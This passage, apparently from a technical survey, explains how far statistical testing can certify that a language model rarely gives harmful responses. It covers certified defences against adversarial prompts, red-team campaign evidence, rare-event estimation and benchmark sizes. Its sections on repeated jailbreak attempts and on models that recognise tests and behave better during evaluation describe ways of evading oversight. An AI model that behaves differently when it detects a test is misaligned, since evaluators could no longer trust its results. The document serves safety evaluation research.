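All the certificates so far bound an average. If ℓ(x) is the probability that the model responds harmfully to prompt x, then

R_g = Σ_x P_g(x)ℓ(x),

so a prompt that hardly anyone sends hardly affects R_g. Someone who wants a harmful response will look for the prompt with the highest ℓ(x). The risk from that person is

max over x of ℓ(x),

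which does not depend on P_g at all. Suppose a model always fails on one prompt that makes up a trillionth of P_g, and never fails on any other. Its failure rate is practically zero and it would pass any test of feasible size, but its maximum is 100%. Ruling out such a prompt by testing would mean trying every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), there are 10^500 prompts of 100 tokens.

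The earlier proofs still hold for the test itself. The testers draw their prompts from P_g, so a clean result has probability (1 − p)^n. But the next user's prompt fails with probability R_g only if it also comes from P_g. The symmetrisation step in the Rademacher proof swaps test prompts with future ones, which is valid only because both have the same distribution. The proof therefore fails at that step if someone picks the future prompts after seeing the chosen system.

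### Repeated attempts

An attacker does not need any skill to get past a certified model, only patience. If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%.

If a model fails on 0.1% of the prompts in a category, an attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. Keeping that chance to 5% over 1,000 attempts requires a failure rate of about 0.005%. Certifying this lower rate takes about 58,400 test prompts per category with no failures, compared with 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts.

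### Allowing small changes to each input

Learning theory can include an adversary and still keep the i.i.d. assumption if it limits what the adversary may do. An input x is drawn from the usual distribution, and the adversary, who knows the model, may replace it with any x′ from a set B(x) of permitted changes. The loss of system h becomes

ℓ̃_h(x) = max over x′ in B(x) of ℓ_h(x′).

For any given h this is a fixed function of x, so symmetrisation works again. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, use this to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate h satisfies

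adversarial risk of h ≤ observed adversarial risk of h + 2Rad_n(ℓ̃) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

for losses between 0 and 1. Rad_n(ℓ̃) is the adversarial Rademacher complexity, the ordinary complexity computed with the new losses. (The constants differ from the earlier bound because this version measures complexity on the actual sample.)

For classifiers that use a weighted sum of features, Yin and colleagues prove that the adversarial complexity is never lower than the ordinary one. It also grows with the number of features unless the sum of the absolute weights is limited. An adversary who can change every feature by 0.01 can move the score by 0.01 times that sum. With 10,000 features and a weight vector of length 1, the sum can reach 100, so these changes can move the score by 1. As an example of the gap in practice, they cite an image classifier that was about 96% accurate on altered training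 pictures but only 47% accurate on altered new ones.

Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, extend the bound to the worst of K classes. With N examples divided equally between the classes, their Theorem 2 states that

worst-class adversarial risk ≤ observed worst-class adversarial risk + 2 max over k of Rad_k(ℓ̃) + 3√(K ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

The proof applies the bound of Yin and colleagues to each class and takes the maximum of both sides. But each of the K bounds can fail with probability δ, so the argument guarantees only that they all hold with probability at least 1 − Kδ. To make that probability at least 1 − δ, the logarithm should be ln(2K/δ). The theorem needs this correction because it covers all candidate models at once, and different candidates can have different worst classes. A frozen model would not need it, because only the bound for its worst class matters. Li and Liu trained on 4,700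 pictures per class from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. At that sample size, the correction raises the last term from 5.9 to 7.6 percentage points at 95% confidence.

Their training method moves weight towards the classes with the highest loss, much like the multi-distribution algorithms. On images altered by a standard set of attacks, it raised worst-class accuracy from 21.7% to 30.1% but lowered average accuracy from 48.6% to 46.0%.

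For a frozen model, the complexity is zero and the exact binomial bound applies. If testers could show that none of 2,995 prompts has a harmful version anywhere in B(x), they could certify that at most 0.1% of prompts have one. Checking all of B(x) is difficult, since a search that finds no harmful version may have missed one.

### Why text has no agreed set of small changes

In the image experiments, B(x) contains every picture whose pixels differ from the original by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range. These changes are almost invisible, so the correct label stays the same.

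Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why this does not carry over to harmful requests. The correct label of a picture depends on the picture, so an adversary who replaces a cat with a dog has not caused an error. A harmful response is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so there is no original prompt the attacker has to stay close to. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, also point out that a malicious user has no reason to hide changes and may add more text than the original request contained.

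The number of words changed in a prompt does not measure how much its meaning has changed. Adding "not" can reverse a request, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. Testers can still choose a set B(x) of variants of a prompt x, but attackers can use prompts outside it.

Rando and colleagues conclude that there is little hope of building defences for language models on principled foundations. That seems right for a general guarantee against all harmful prompts, but several methods give proofs of narrower claims.

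### What certificates for language models cover

The simplest guarantee comes from the erase-and-check procedure of Kumar and colleagues, which protects a filter for harmful requests against added text. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the procedure blocks the prompt. When an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of a request, one of these versions is the original request, so the procedure blocks the altered prompt whenever the filter flags the original.

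This turns a worst case into an average that testers can measure. If a fixed, deterministic filter flags all of 2,995 harmful requests drawn from a category, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of such requests can get through, even if an adversary adds the worst possible sequence of up to d tokens. In the experiments, a filter based on Llama 2, an older open model, detected 92% of harmful requests. With d = 20, the procedure classified 97% of safe prompts correctly.

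The guarantee doesn't cover paraphrases, and it quickly comes to require a lot of computation if the added tokens can be anywhere. For a 100-token prompt with up to five added tokens in unknown positions, the filter would have to check about 79 million versions.

Randomised smoothing covers replaced tokens. It runs a filter on many randomly altered copies of a prompt and uses the average result. Suppose each token is hidden with probability β, and an attacker changes d tokens. If all d are hidden, the copy looks exactly as it would have without the attack, which happens with probability β^d. The filter may fail on every other copy, so if it flags a share s of the copies of the original prompt, it flags at least

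s − (1 − β^d)

of the copies of the altered one. With s = 95% and β = 0.9, two changed tokens leave at least 76%. If the system blocks a prompt when at least half of the copies are flagged, the guarantee holds for up to five changes. But the filter then has to recognise harmful requests with nine tokens in ten hidden.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, prove that no better bound is possible from s alone. They also analyse random replacement of tokens, which gives a guarantee at least as strong for the same s. Using it, they certified a filter based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens per prompt on AdvBench. The average was 6.41 for a filter based on Llama 3 when changes were limited to a region at the end of the prompt. Each certificate covers token changes to a single prompt. According to *CluCERT* (2025), certificates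 based on hiding words are ineffective against changes that preserve the meaning.

Some certificates depend on an assumption about the attacker. *SmoothLLM* (2023) describes a defence that randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attacker's added text never works once k or more of its characters have changed. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found that attack success rates on two older models fell roughly exponentially with the number of changed characters but did not reach zero, with one fitted curve levelling off at 1.3%. They therefore assume only that the added text fails with probability at least 1 − ε after such changes, and estimate ε from experiments. This assumption is more realistic, but the estimate is an average over the attacks they tried, so another attack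 may succeed more often.

One guarantee does hold for every possible prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, consider chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering health questions. A general model proposes a response y to the prompt x. A second model, trained only on text about the permitted subject, calculates a probability G(y) for the response without seeing the prompt. The system releases the response only if

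L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) G(y),

where L(y|x) is the general model's probability of giving that response, N is the response's length in tokens and k sets the strictness. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times in total. Each attempt produces and releases y with probability at most 2^(kN)G(y), so the system as a whole gives that response with probability at most

T × 2^(kN) G(y).

The prompt does not appear in this bound, so no choice of prompt can raise it. But the bound applies to only one exact response at a time. Bounding the probability of any harmful response this way would require adding up the bounds for every possible harmful wording. If there were a trillion such wordings, each with a bound of one in a billion, the sum would be 1,000, which is uninformative because a probability never exceeds 1. Emde and colleagues therefore check the bound on a finite set of unwanted responses.

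### Prompts chosen one after another

Online learning theory places no limit on how the adversary chooses prompts. In each round, the adversary picks a prompt using everything that has happened so far, the learner labels it harmful or harmless, and the adversary reveals the correct label. The matching measure of complexity is sequential Rademacher complexity, which *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) defines as

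max over strategies z of E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σ_t ℓ_h(z_t(σ_1, …, σ_(t−1))) ].

Unlike in the classical complexity, each prompt z_t may depend on the earlier coin tosses. *Online Learning* (2011) shows that a distribution-dependent version equals the classical complexity for i.i.d. data.

The difference matters even for a filter that flags every prompt scoring above a threshold. For 5,000 prompts drawn in advance, the ordinary complexity of its decisions is at most about 0.06. An adversary who sees each sign before choosing the next prompt can always pick a score in the middle of the range of thresholds that match all the signs so far. Some threshold then matches every sign, so the complexity reaches its maximum of 1/2, even though the VC dimension of this class is only 1. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues,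 2021) shows that the Littlestone dimension replaces the VC dimension against such an adversary. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes in a row that an adversary can force while some rule in the class still fits all the labels. It is infinite for thresholds on a continuous score and 10 for a list of 1,024 thresholds.

Sequential complexity bounds the learner's regret, which is how many more mistakes it makes than the best fixed rule in the class. According to *Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning* (2021), the lowest achievable average regret is within a factor of 2 of the worst-case sequential complexity. For Littlestone dimension d and T rounds, Alon and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable total regret is of order √(dT). With 1,024 thresholds and a million prompts, that is about 3,200 extra mistakes, or 0.3% of the prompts, ignoring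 constants.

Low regret, like small excess risk, does not mean few failures. A learner whose class contains only one frozen model has zero regret even if that model fails on every prompt. The learner must also see the correct label after every round and keep updating the filter, so the result does not apply to a system that is tested once and then released.

Alon and colleagues also study random samples from a stream of items that an adversary chooses, which leads to a practical guarantee. Suppose an operator reviews each response with probability 0.3%, and users cannot predict which ones. Each harmful response then escapes review with probability 0.997, whatever the users have learned so far. If a million responses include at least 1,000 harmful ones, the probability that all of them escape is at most 0.997^1000, or about 5%. An operator who reviews about 3,000 of the million responses this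 way and finds no harm can therefore conclude, with about 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.1% of the million were harmful. This guarantee covers only past traffic, since users may later find better ways to elicit harmful responses.

### Certifying a testing procedure

Before release, testers can put an upper bound on how often a particular procedure for finding failures succeeds. They first write down the procedure, including who or what carries it out, how many messages each run may send and what counts as success. Let S be the probability that a new run gets a harmful response from the frozen model. Independent runs are i.i.d. trials, even if each run adapts to the model's replies, so the exact binomial bound applies to S. If none of 59 runs succeeds, S is at most 5% at 95% confidence.

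*Lumos* (2025) describes a programming language for such specifications. A short program generates i.i.d. test prompts, and the system computes a Clopper–Pearson interval from the results. The same approach can also show that a model is unsafe. *BEAVER* (2025) tested five models on 300 prompts from a stated distribution of adversarial contexts about privacy. It found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the contexts were risky for each model.

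Testers can also list several procedures and treat each one like a harm category. If every procedure passes its own test, the worst-group argument bounds the highest success rate on the list without correcting for the number of procedures. The certificate doesn't cover unlisted procedures, or listed ones with a larger budget. It also stops applying to real attackers once one of them publishes a successful prompt, because the others no longer start from scratch.

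Each campaign counts as one trial, however many messages it contains, because a poor start can make all the later messages less likely to succeed. Suppose ten experts each run a campaign of 100 messages and none succeeds. Counting the 1,000 messages as independent trials would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate per message, whereas counting the ten campaigns gives an upper bound of 26% on the success rate per campaign.

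### When a failed campaign is evidence of safety

A low S may only mean that the procedure is bad at finding failures. Kaur therefore compares two success rates, q_1 on unsafe models and q_0 on acceptable ones. After n independent campaigns without a success, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

[(1 − q_1)/(1 − q_0)]^n.

With q_1 = 0.9 and q_0 = 0.1, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth, so even odds become a 10% chance. Kaur calculates that if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%, a passive test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence.

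| Success rate on unsafe models | Success rate on acceptable models | Failed campaigns | Factor by which the odds of "unsafe" fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| 90% | 10% | 2 | 81 |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 1 |

The last row shows why a high attack success rate is not enough. If a procedure succeeds equally often on both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence about which kind a model is.

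To estimate q_1, Kaur recommends running the procedure on a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. If it succeeds in all of 20 runs, q_1 is at least 86% at 95% confidence. If q_0 is 10%, one failed campaign on the tested model then lowers the odds by a factor of at least 6.5. Measuring q_0 is harder because testers need a model they already know is acceptable, but an upper limit is enough for a cautious calculation.

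### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in the test as in real use. That assumption is wrong if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, or if an attacker chooses prompts where the model fails. In both cases, the failures are concentrated in situations the testers did not sample.

Kaur points out that a positive control then overstates q_1, because the reference model may not behave differently in tests. Suppose an unsafe model recognises 80% of campaigns as tests, independently each time, and never responds harmfully when it does. The procedure's real success rate on that model is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, instead of 90%. With q_0 still at 10%, it takes 24 failed campaigns to provide the evidence that one seemed to provide.

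Recognition is unlikely to be independent from one campaign to the next, which further weakens the evidence from repeated campaigns. If there is a 50% chance that an unsafe model recognises the whole test set-up and behaves well throughout, even a million campaigns that elicit no unsafe behaviour cannot reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by more than half. Kaur generalises this using the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information. If everything the testers see depends on the model only through a single decision about how to behave, they cannot learn more about the model from all the tests combined than they would from knowing that decision.

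Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts a number on the problem. Suppose a model may fail only under a condition that holds for a share a of test prompts and a share b of real ones. For testers who draw n prompts passively, any estimate of the real failure rate has an average error of at least

(b/4)(1 − a)^n

for some model of this kind, if the model fails every time the condition holds or never fails. In the earlier spelling-mistake example, a is one in 100,000 and b is 90%, so the error after 2,995 prompts is at least 22 percentage points.

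For testers who choose their prompts adaptively, the corresponding bound is only (a/4)(1 − na), or about 0.0002 percentage points here. The proof places the failures at random, so they are as rare in real use as in the test. To get failures that are common in use but that testers cannot find, Srivastava has to assume that cryptography hides the condition. The theorems therefore do not rule out that skilled testers could find such conditions when they are not hidden by cryptography.

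Srivastava also considers testers who can inspect the model's internal state and sample from real use. Even with a perfect detector for the condition, the stated formula requires about 99 million samples to estimate the failure rate to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. The number is this high largely because the formula uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare failures. Random review of live traffic needs only about 3,000 responses to put a limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, and it involves no separate test that the model could recognise. However, it detects harmful responses only after users have received them.

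## Can rare failures be measured with fewer samples?

If a model responds harmfully to a prompt one time in 10,000, testers who sample 10,000 responses will see one harmful response on average, and 37% of the time they will see none. Engineers who study rare breakdowns have the same problem. One standard remedy is to simulate a version of the system that breaks more often, then adjust the estimated failure rate to account for the change. For language models, this method can greatly reduce the number of responses needed for each prompt, but not the number of prompts needed to certify a harm category.

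### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Take a single prompt x. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives response y, and let h(y) be 1 if y is harmful and 0 otherwise. The failure rate on this prompt is

ℓ(x) = Σ_y p(y)h(y).

Suppose the testers also have an altered model, perhaps one with weakened refusals, which gives response y with probability q(y). They draw n responses from the altered model and count each harmful one as w(y) = p(y)/q(y) failures instead of one. This is importance sampling. The average count is correct for the same reason as when testers reweight prompts:

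Σ_y q(y)w(y)h(y) = Σ_y p(y)h(y) = ℓ(x).

The estimate is unbiased as long as the altered model can produce every harmful response the original can. Testers have to estimate the weights for prompts, but they can calculate the weights for responses exactly, because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes.

Suppose the original model fails 0.01% of the time and every harmful response is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model. In 1,000 responses from the altered model, the testers see about 100 harmful ones and count each as 0.001 of a failure. Their estimate is 0.1/1,000, or 0.01%, with a standard error of about 9.5% of that value. Sampling the original model directly would take about 1.1 million responses to reach the same precision.

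Each sampled response contributes w(y)h(y), and the average square of this is Σ q(y)w(y)²h(y), or Σ p(y)w(y)h(y). The variance of the estimate is therefore

(1/n) × [Σ_y p(y)h(y)w(y) − ℓ(x)²].

The sum equals ℓ(x) times the average weight of the original model's harmful responses. The sum is small if the altered model makes all of these responses much more likely, but it can be very large if the altered model makes some of them less likely. The ideal altered model would give only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the original. Every weight would then equal ℓ(x) and the variance would be zero, but building such a model would require already knowing all the harmful responses.

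The weights vary widely for long responses because each weight is a product over all the tokens. If the logarithm of p/q has a standard deviation of 0.1 per token, independently across tokens, the logarithm of the full weight has a standard deviation of 2 after 400 tokens. By the earlier rule of thumb, n weighted responses then carry about as much information as n/55 unweighted ones.

### How often one prompt leads to harm

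Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured rare failures by brute force. They sent 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. The table compares the single response each model gives to a request when it always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) with 10,000 randomly sampled responses to the same request.

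| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these could be mistakes by the automatic judge. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in 10,000 such responses. But the same judge flagged nothing for 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B. If its mistakes are spread evenly over requests, it wrongly flags at most about 0.002% of that model's responses. Mistakes at that rate could not explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, although the judge may be less accurate on other models.

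To estimate such rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues build the altered model by activation steering. They average the model's internal activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, and take the difference as a direction associated with refusal. Removing part of that direction while the model runs makes it refuse less often, without any training. Two optional adjustments keep the altered model close to the original. The first mixes a share α of the original model's probabilities into the altered model's at each token, and the second switches to the original model after the first t tokens. With both, no weight can exceed (1/α)^t, which is 32 for α = 1/2 and t = 5. Angell and colleagues choose the settings using a pilot on 10% of the requests.

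The resulting estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate rates of around 0.01%. However, the comparison leaves out requests that produced no failure in 10,000 direct samples, so it does not test the method on the rarest failures. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated failure rate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to check by direct sampling.

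When another language model reworded each request in 25 ordinary ways, the estimated failure rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. One rewording of the request above raised the estimate to 0.15%. An accurate failure rate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about the rate for another prompt with the same meaning.

### Amplify, locate, estimate

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, get their altered model from the safety training itself. They compare a model before and after fine-tuning that was meant to remove some failure. In their main example, the model should compare two secret tokens in constant time, and it fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak the secret. The method has three steps:

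1. **Amplify.** For every possible next token, take the log-probability before fine-tuning minus the one after it. Add α times this difference to the earlier model's log-probability and rescale. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the earlier one. Positive values reverse the fine-tuning further, until failures become common.
2. **Locate.** Draw 128 responses at each of several values of α and measure how far the model's output has moved from the earlier model's. The movement levels off as nearly all responses become failures, so the testers can choose a value α* below that point without labelling anything.
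3. **Estimate.** Label 1,024 new responses at α*, then extrapolate the logarithm of the failure rate in a straight line back to α = −1.

A line usually needs measurements at two points, but one is enough here. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of p_α(y) over all harmful responses y, so

d ln P/dα = Σ_(harmful y) [p_α(y)/P(α)] × d ln p_α(y)/dα.

The slope is therefore the average rate of change of log-probability across the failures at α. We can compute this rate for each failure in the sample from the two models' token probabilities.

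In the main example, 124 of the 1,024 responses at α* = 4.5 were failures, a rate of 12%. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units away from α*. If the slope were 1.5, its failure rate would be 12% × e^(−8.25), or about 0.003%. Overstating the slope by 10% would make the estimate too low by a factor of 2.3.

Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 estimates against direct counts, for rates as low as about 0.001%, and 37 were within a factor of three. All the tests used one model, Qwen3-8B, on fixed prompts that asked for short pieces of code. The method also requires access to both models' token probabilities, which outside testers often lack.

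### Failures that the altered model never shows

The same 1,024 responses can also give an importance-sampling estimate, and comparing the two estimates shows where reweighting fails. The table covers five of the 12 failure rates that Reichherzer and colleagues estimated on harder coding tasks. Coverage is the share of the target model's failing programs that also appeared among the amplified model's failures.

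| Coverage | Failure rate by direct count | ALE estimate ÷ direct count | Reweighted estimate ÷ direct count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 97% | 0.019% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

Reweighting was more accurate when coverage was high, but when coverage was low its estimates could be far too high or far too low. To see why, suppose a model gives harmful instructions as prose 0.001% of the time and as computer code 0.099% of the time, for a total of 0.1%. The altered model gives them as prose in 20% of responses and as code in 0.001%.

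In 99% of tests with 1,000 responses, no harmful code appears. The estimate is then about 0.001%, a hundredth of the true rate, with an apparent standard error of only 6%. In the other 1% of tests, usually one piece of harmful code appears and counts as 99 failures, which raises the estimate to 9.9%. These results average to the correct 0.1%, so the method is unbiased even though almost every test is wrong by a factor of about 100.

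The error bars do not account for failures missing from the sample. In the first row of the table, the 95% interval for the reweighted estimate ran from 0.008 to 0.020 times the direct count. Testers cannot check coverage either, because that requires a large sample of the original model's failures.

ALE's straight line avoided the largest errors in these tests, but it could fail in the same way. In the prose and code example, nearly all the failures at the amplified setting are prose, so the slope would describe only how fast prose failures become rarer. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original, unaltered model and repeatedly shifts computation towards partial responses that look more likely to end in the rare event. This method could still miss harmful responses that begin like harmless ones.

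### Rare responses and rare prompts

The discussion so far concerns ℓ(x), the failure rate on one prompt, but a certificate for a category concerns R_g, the average of ℓ(x) over the prompts in P_g. To see how far the new methods help, suppose they gave testers the exact value of ℓ(x) for every prompt they drew.

They would still need 2,995 prompts. A flawed model might always fail on slightly more than 0.1% of prompts and never on the rest. If the sample misses those prompts, every value is zero, just as for a perfect model, so the earlier argument still applies. Better estimates for each prompt remove the uncertainty from the model's varying responses, but not from the choice of prompts.

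The methods help most with a model like model B in the first section, which fails equally often on every prompt. If testers knew that they had such a model, they could measure just one prompt. Knowing only that no prompt fails more than 1% of the time would also help. Risky prompts would then have to make up more than 10% of any category with a failure rate above 0.1%, and 29 prompts with ℓ(x) = 0 would rule that out at 95% confidence. But testing a sample of prompts cannot establish a limit on the failure rate of every prompt, which is the same problem as limiting what an adversary can find.

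### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the failure rates of prompts that nobody has tested. They measure ℓ(x) for a few hundred prompts and extrapolate from the riskiest ones. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the score

ψ(x) = −ln(−ln ℓ(x))

has a simple tail, in which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it.

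Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have failure rates above 0.01% and the top 0.1% have failure rates above 0.1%. Then −ln ℓ(x) falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, as the share of prompts becomes ten times smaller. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 100,000 prompts will have −ln ℓ(x) = 6.9 × 0.75², or 3.9, which is a failure rate of about 2%. For the riskiest of a billion prompts, the forecast failure rate is about 29%.

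Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure rate among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the prompts, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a model can calculate in a single pass, rather than that of any harmful response.

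Angell and colleagues replace that stand-in with their own estimates of ℓ(x). They report that results on 30% of their reworded requests predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both parts. The result is therefore weak evidence about new requests.

The forecasts assume that test and future prompts come from the same distribution, and that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the observed data. If one prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model fail, the riskiest of 1,000 ordinary prompts may not reveal this failure. A forecast that is too low a third of the time cannot serve as a 95% upper bound, but it can help a developer decide which risks to test further.

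### Searching for rare prompts

Importance sampling can also be applied to the prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a simplified version of the problem, in which each prompt's tokens are drawn independently and a formula gives the prompt's probability. The model always picks its most likely next token, and a "failure" occurs when it picks one particular token. Wu and Hilton chose tokens that the model outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4 billion random prompts through each of three tiny models.

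The most accurate methods used the model's gradients to find prompts that favour the target token, sampled those more often and reweighted the results. These methods work only if they find at least one prompt that causes the failure, which can be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, yet the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

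They therefore also tried a method that can estimate the failure rate without finding a failure. It splits the model's final internal activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines parts from different prompts. A sample of 65,536 prompts yields about 4 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than simple random sampling.

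*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same set-up but breaks the rare event into easier steps. An event with a probability of one in a million can be reached in six steps that each have a probability of one in ten. The algorithm starts with many activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies and slightly changes them, and repeats. With 1,000 activations per step, the standard error would be about 23% of the true value if the copies behaved like independent draws. Direct sampling would need about 18 million prompts to achieve the same error.

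The changed copies must resemble activations that real prompts would produce. The algorithm checks this using a fitted distribution, so any misfit biases the estimate. In the experiments, importance sampling over prompts often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The new method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older recombination method did better because it tended to overestimate. Overestimating is safer in a safety test, but neither method limits how often an estimate will be too low.

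These methods address rare prompts, unlike those that only resample responses. But real requests are not strings of independent tokens, so Wu and Hilton suggest generating prompts with a second language model instead. The estimate would then apply to that model's prompts, which may differ from what users send.

### From estimates to bounds

An importance-sampling estimate becomes a valid upper bound if testers know how much more likely the altered model makes every harmful response. In the first example, the factor was 1,000. If 100 of 1,000 responses are failures, the exact upper bound is about 12% for the altered model's failure rate, and therefore 0.012% for the original's. Direct sampling would need about 25,000 responses without a failure to show the same. For a single prompt, this method avoids the usual 1/ε sample requirement. But testers have to assume the factor of 1,000, because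 the altered model rarely writes the responses that would violate it.

Lower bounds need no such assumption. Nazeri and colleagues treat the possible responses to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token, and multiply the token probabilities along a path to get the probability of reaching each point. They count a response as harmful once it contains something harmful, whatever follows. Their algorithm follows the branches that look most dangerous and adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. This total cannot exceed the true failure rate, because including the missed branches could only increase it.

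In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, the tree search used about 1,000 tokens on a single prompt and showed that the failure rate was at least 6 × 10⁻⁷. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens gave an upper bound of about 5%. The lower bound proves that harm is possible, and the search produces examples that developers can use for training. The lower bound cannot certify safety, because the true rate could be anywhere between the two bounds.

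In principle, testers could get an upper bound from the tree by adding up the probabilities of the harmless responses and subtracting the total from 1. They would have to follow each response to its end, since a harmless beginning can turn harmful. If no complete response had a probability above one in a million, proving a failure rate of at most 0.1% would take at least 999,000 responses. Random sampling needs 2,995 responses for the same bound at 95% confidence.

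Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, offer a guarantee about repeated attempts. Let T be the number of responses to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. Their method predicts a lower bound L(x) on T from the prompt alone. It then adjusts the predictions on a separate set of prompts, with a limited number of responses to each, so that

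Pr(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 90%

for a new random prompt X, up to a margin of error, with high confidence over the data used for the adjustment. The responses to one prompt may depend on each other, but the prompts must be i.i.d. In an experiment with Llama 3.2 1B and about 100,000 sentence openings, the share of prompts that met their bounds was close to the intended 90%.

The 90% is an average over all prompts, including easy ones, so an L(x) of 500 for one prompt does not mean that prompt has a 90% chance of producing 499 safe responses. Davidov and colleagues also warn that the guarantee may not hold among prompts selected for their high bounds, or within a subgroup. A harm category that makes up 5% of prompts could produce an unsafe response on every first attempt without violating the guarantee.

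Testers could adjust the predictions separately for each category and ask for 99.9% instead of 90%. But the theorem's margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of prompts, so even in the most favourable case, reducing it to 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence would take about 21 million prompts per category.

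## What do published safety evaluations establish about rare harms?

Most published safety results come from plain counting, often on a few hundred prompts. In July 2026, Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, audited eight widely used test suites to see what a clean result on each could show. The audit takes only the number of prompts from each suite and assumes the failure rates, so it describes what a test of that size can detect, regardless of which model is tested. The table covers five of the eight suites.

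| Suite | Prompts | 95% upper bound after a clean result | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12.2% |

None of the eight suites has the 2,995 prompts needed for a limit of 0.1%, but seven have the 299 needed for a limit of 1%.

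SafetyBench, the largest suite, is a poor example because it consists of multiple-choice questions about safety and includes no prompts meant to provoke a harmful response. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests used to check for needless refusals. Kaur admits that the suites measure different things, but puts them on one scale because people cite all of them to support the same kind of claim.

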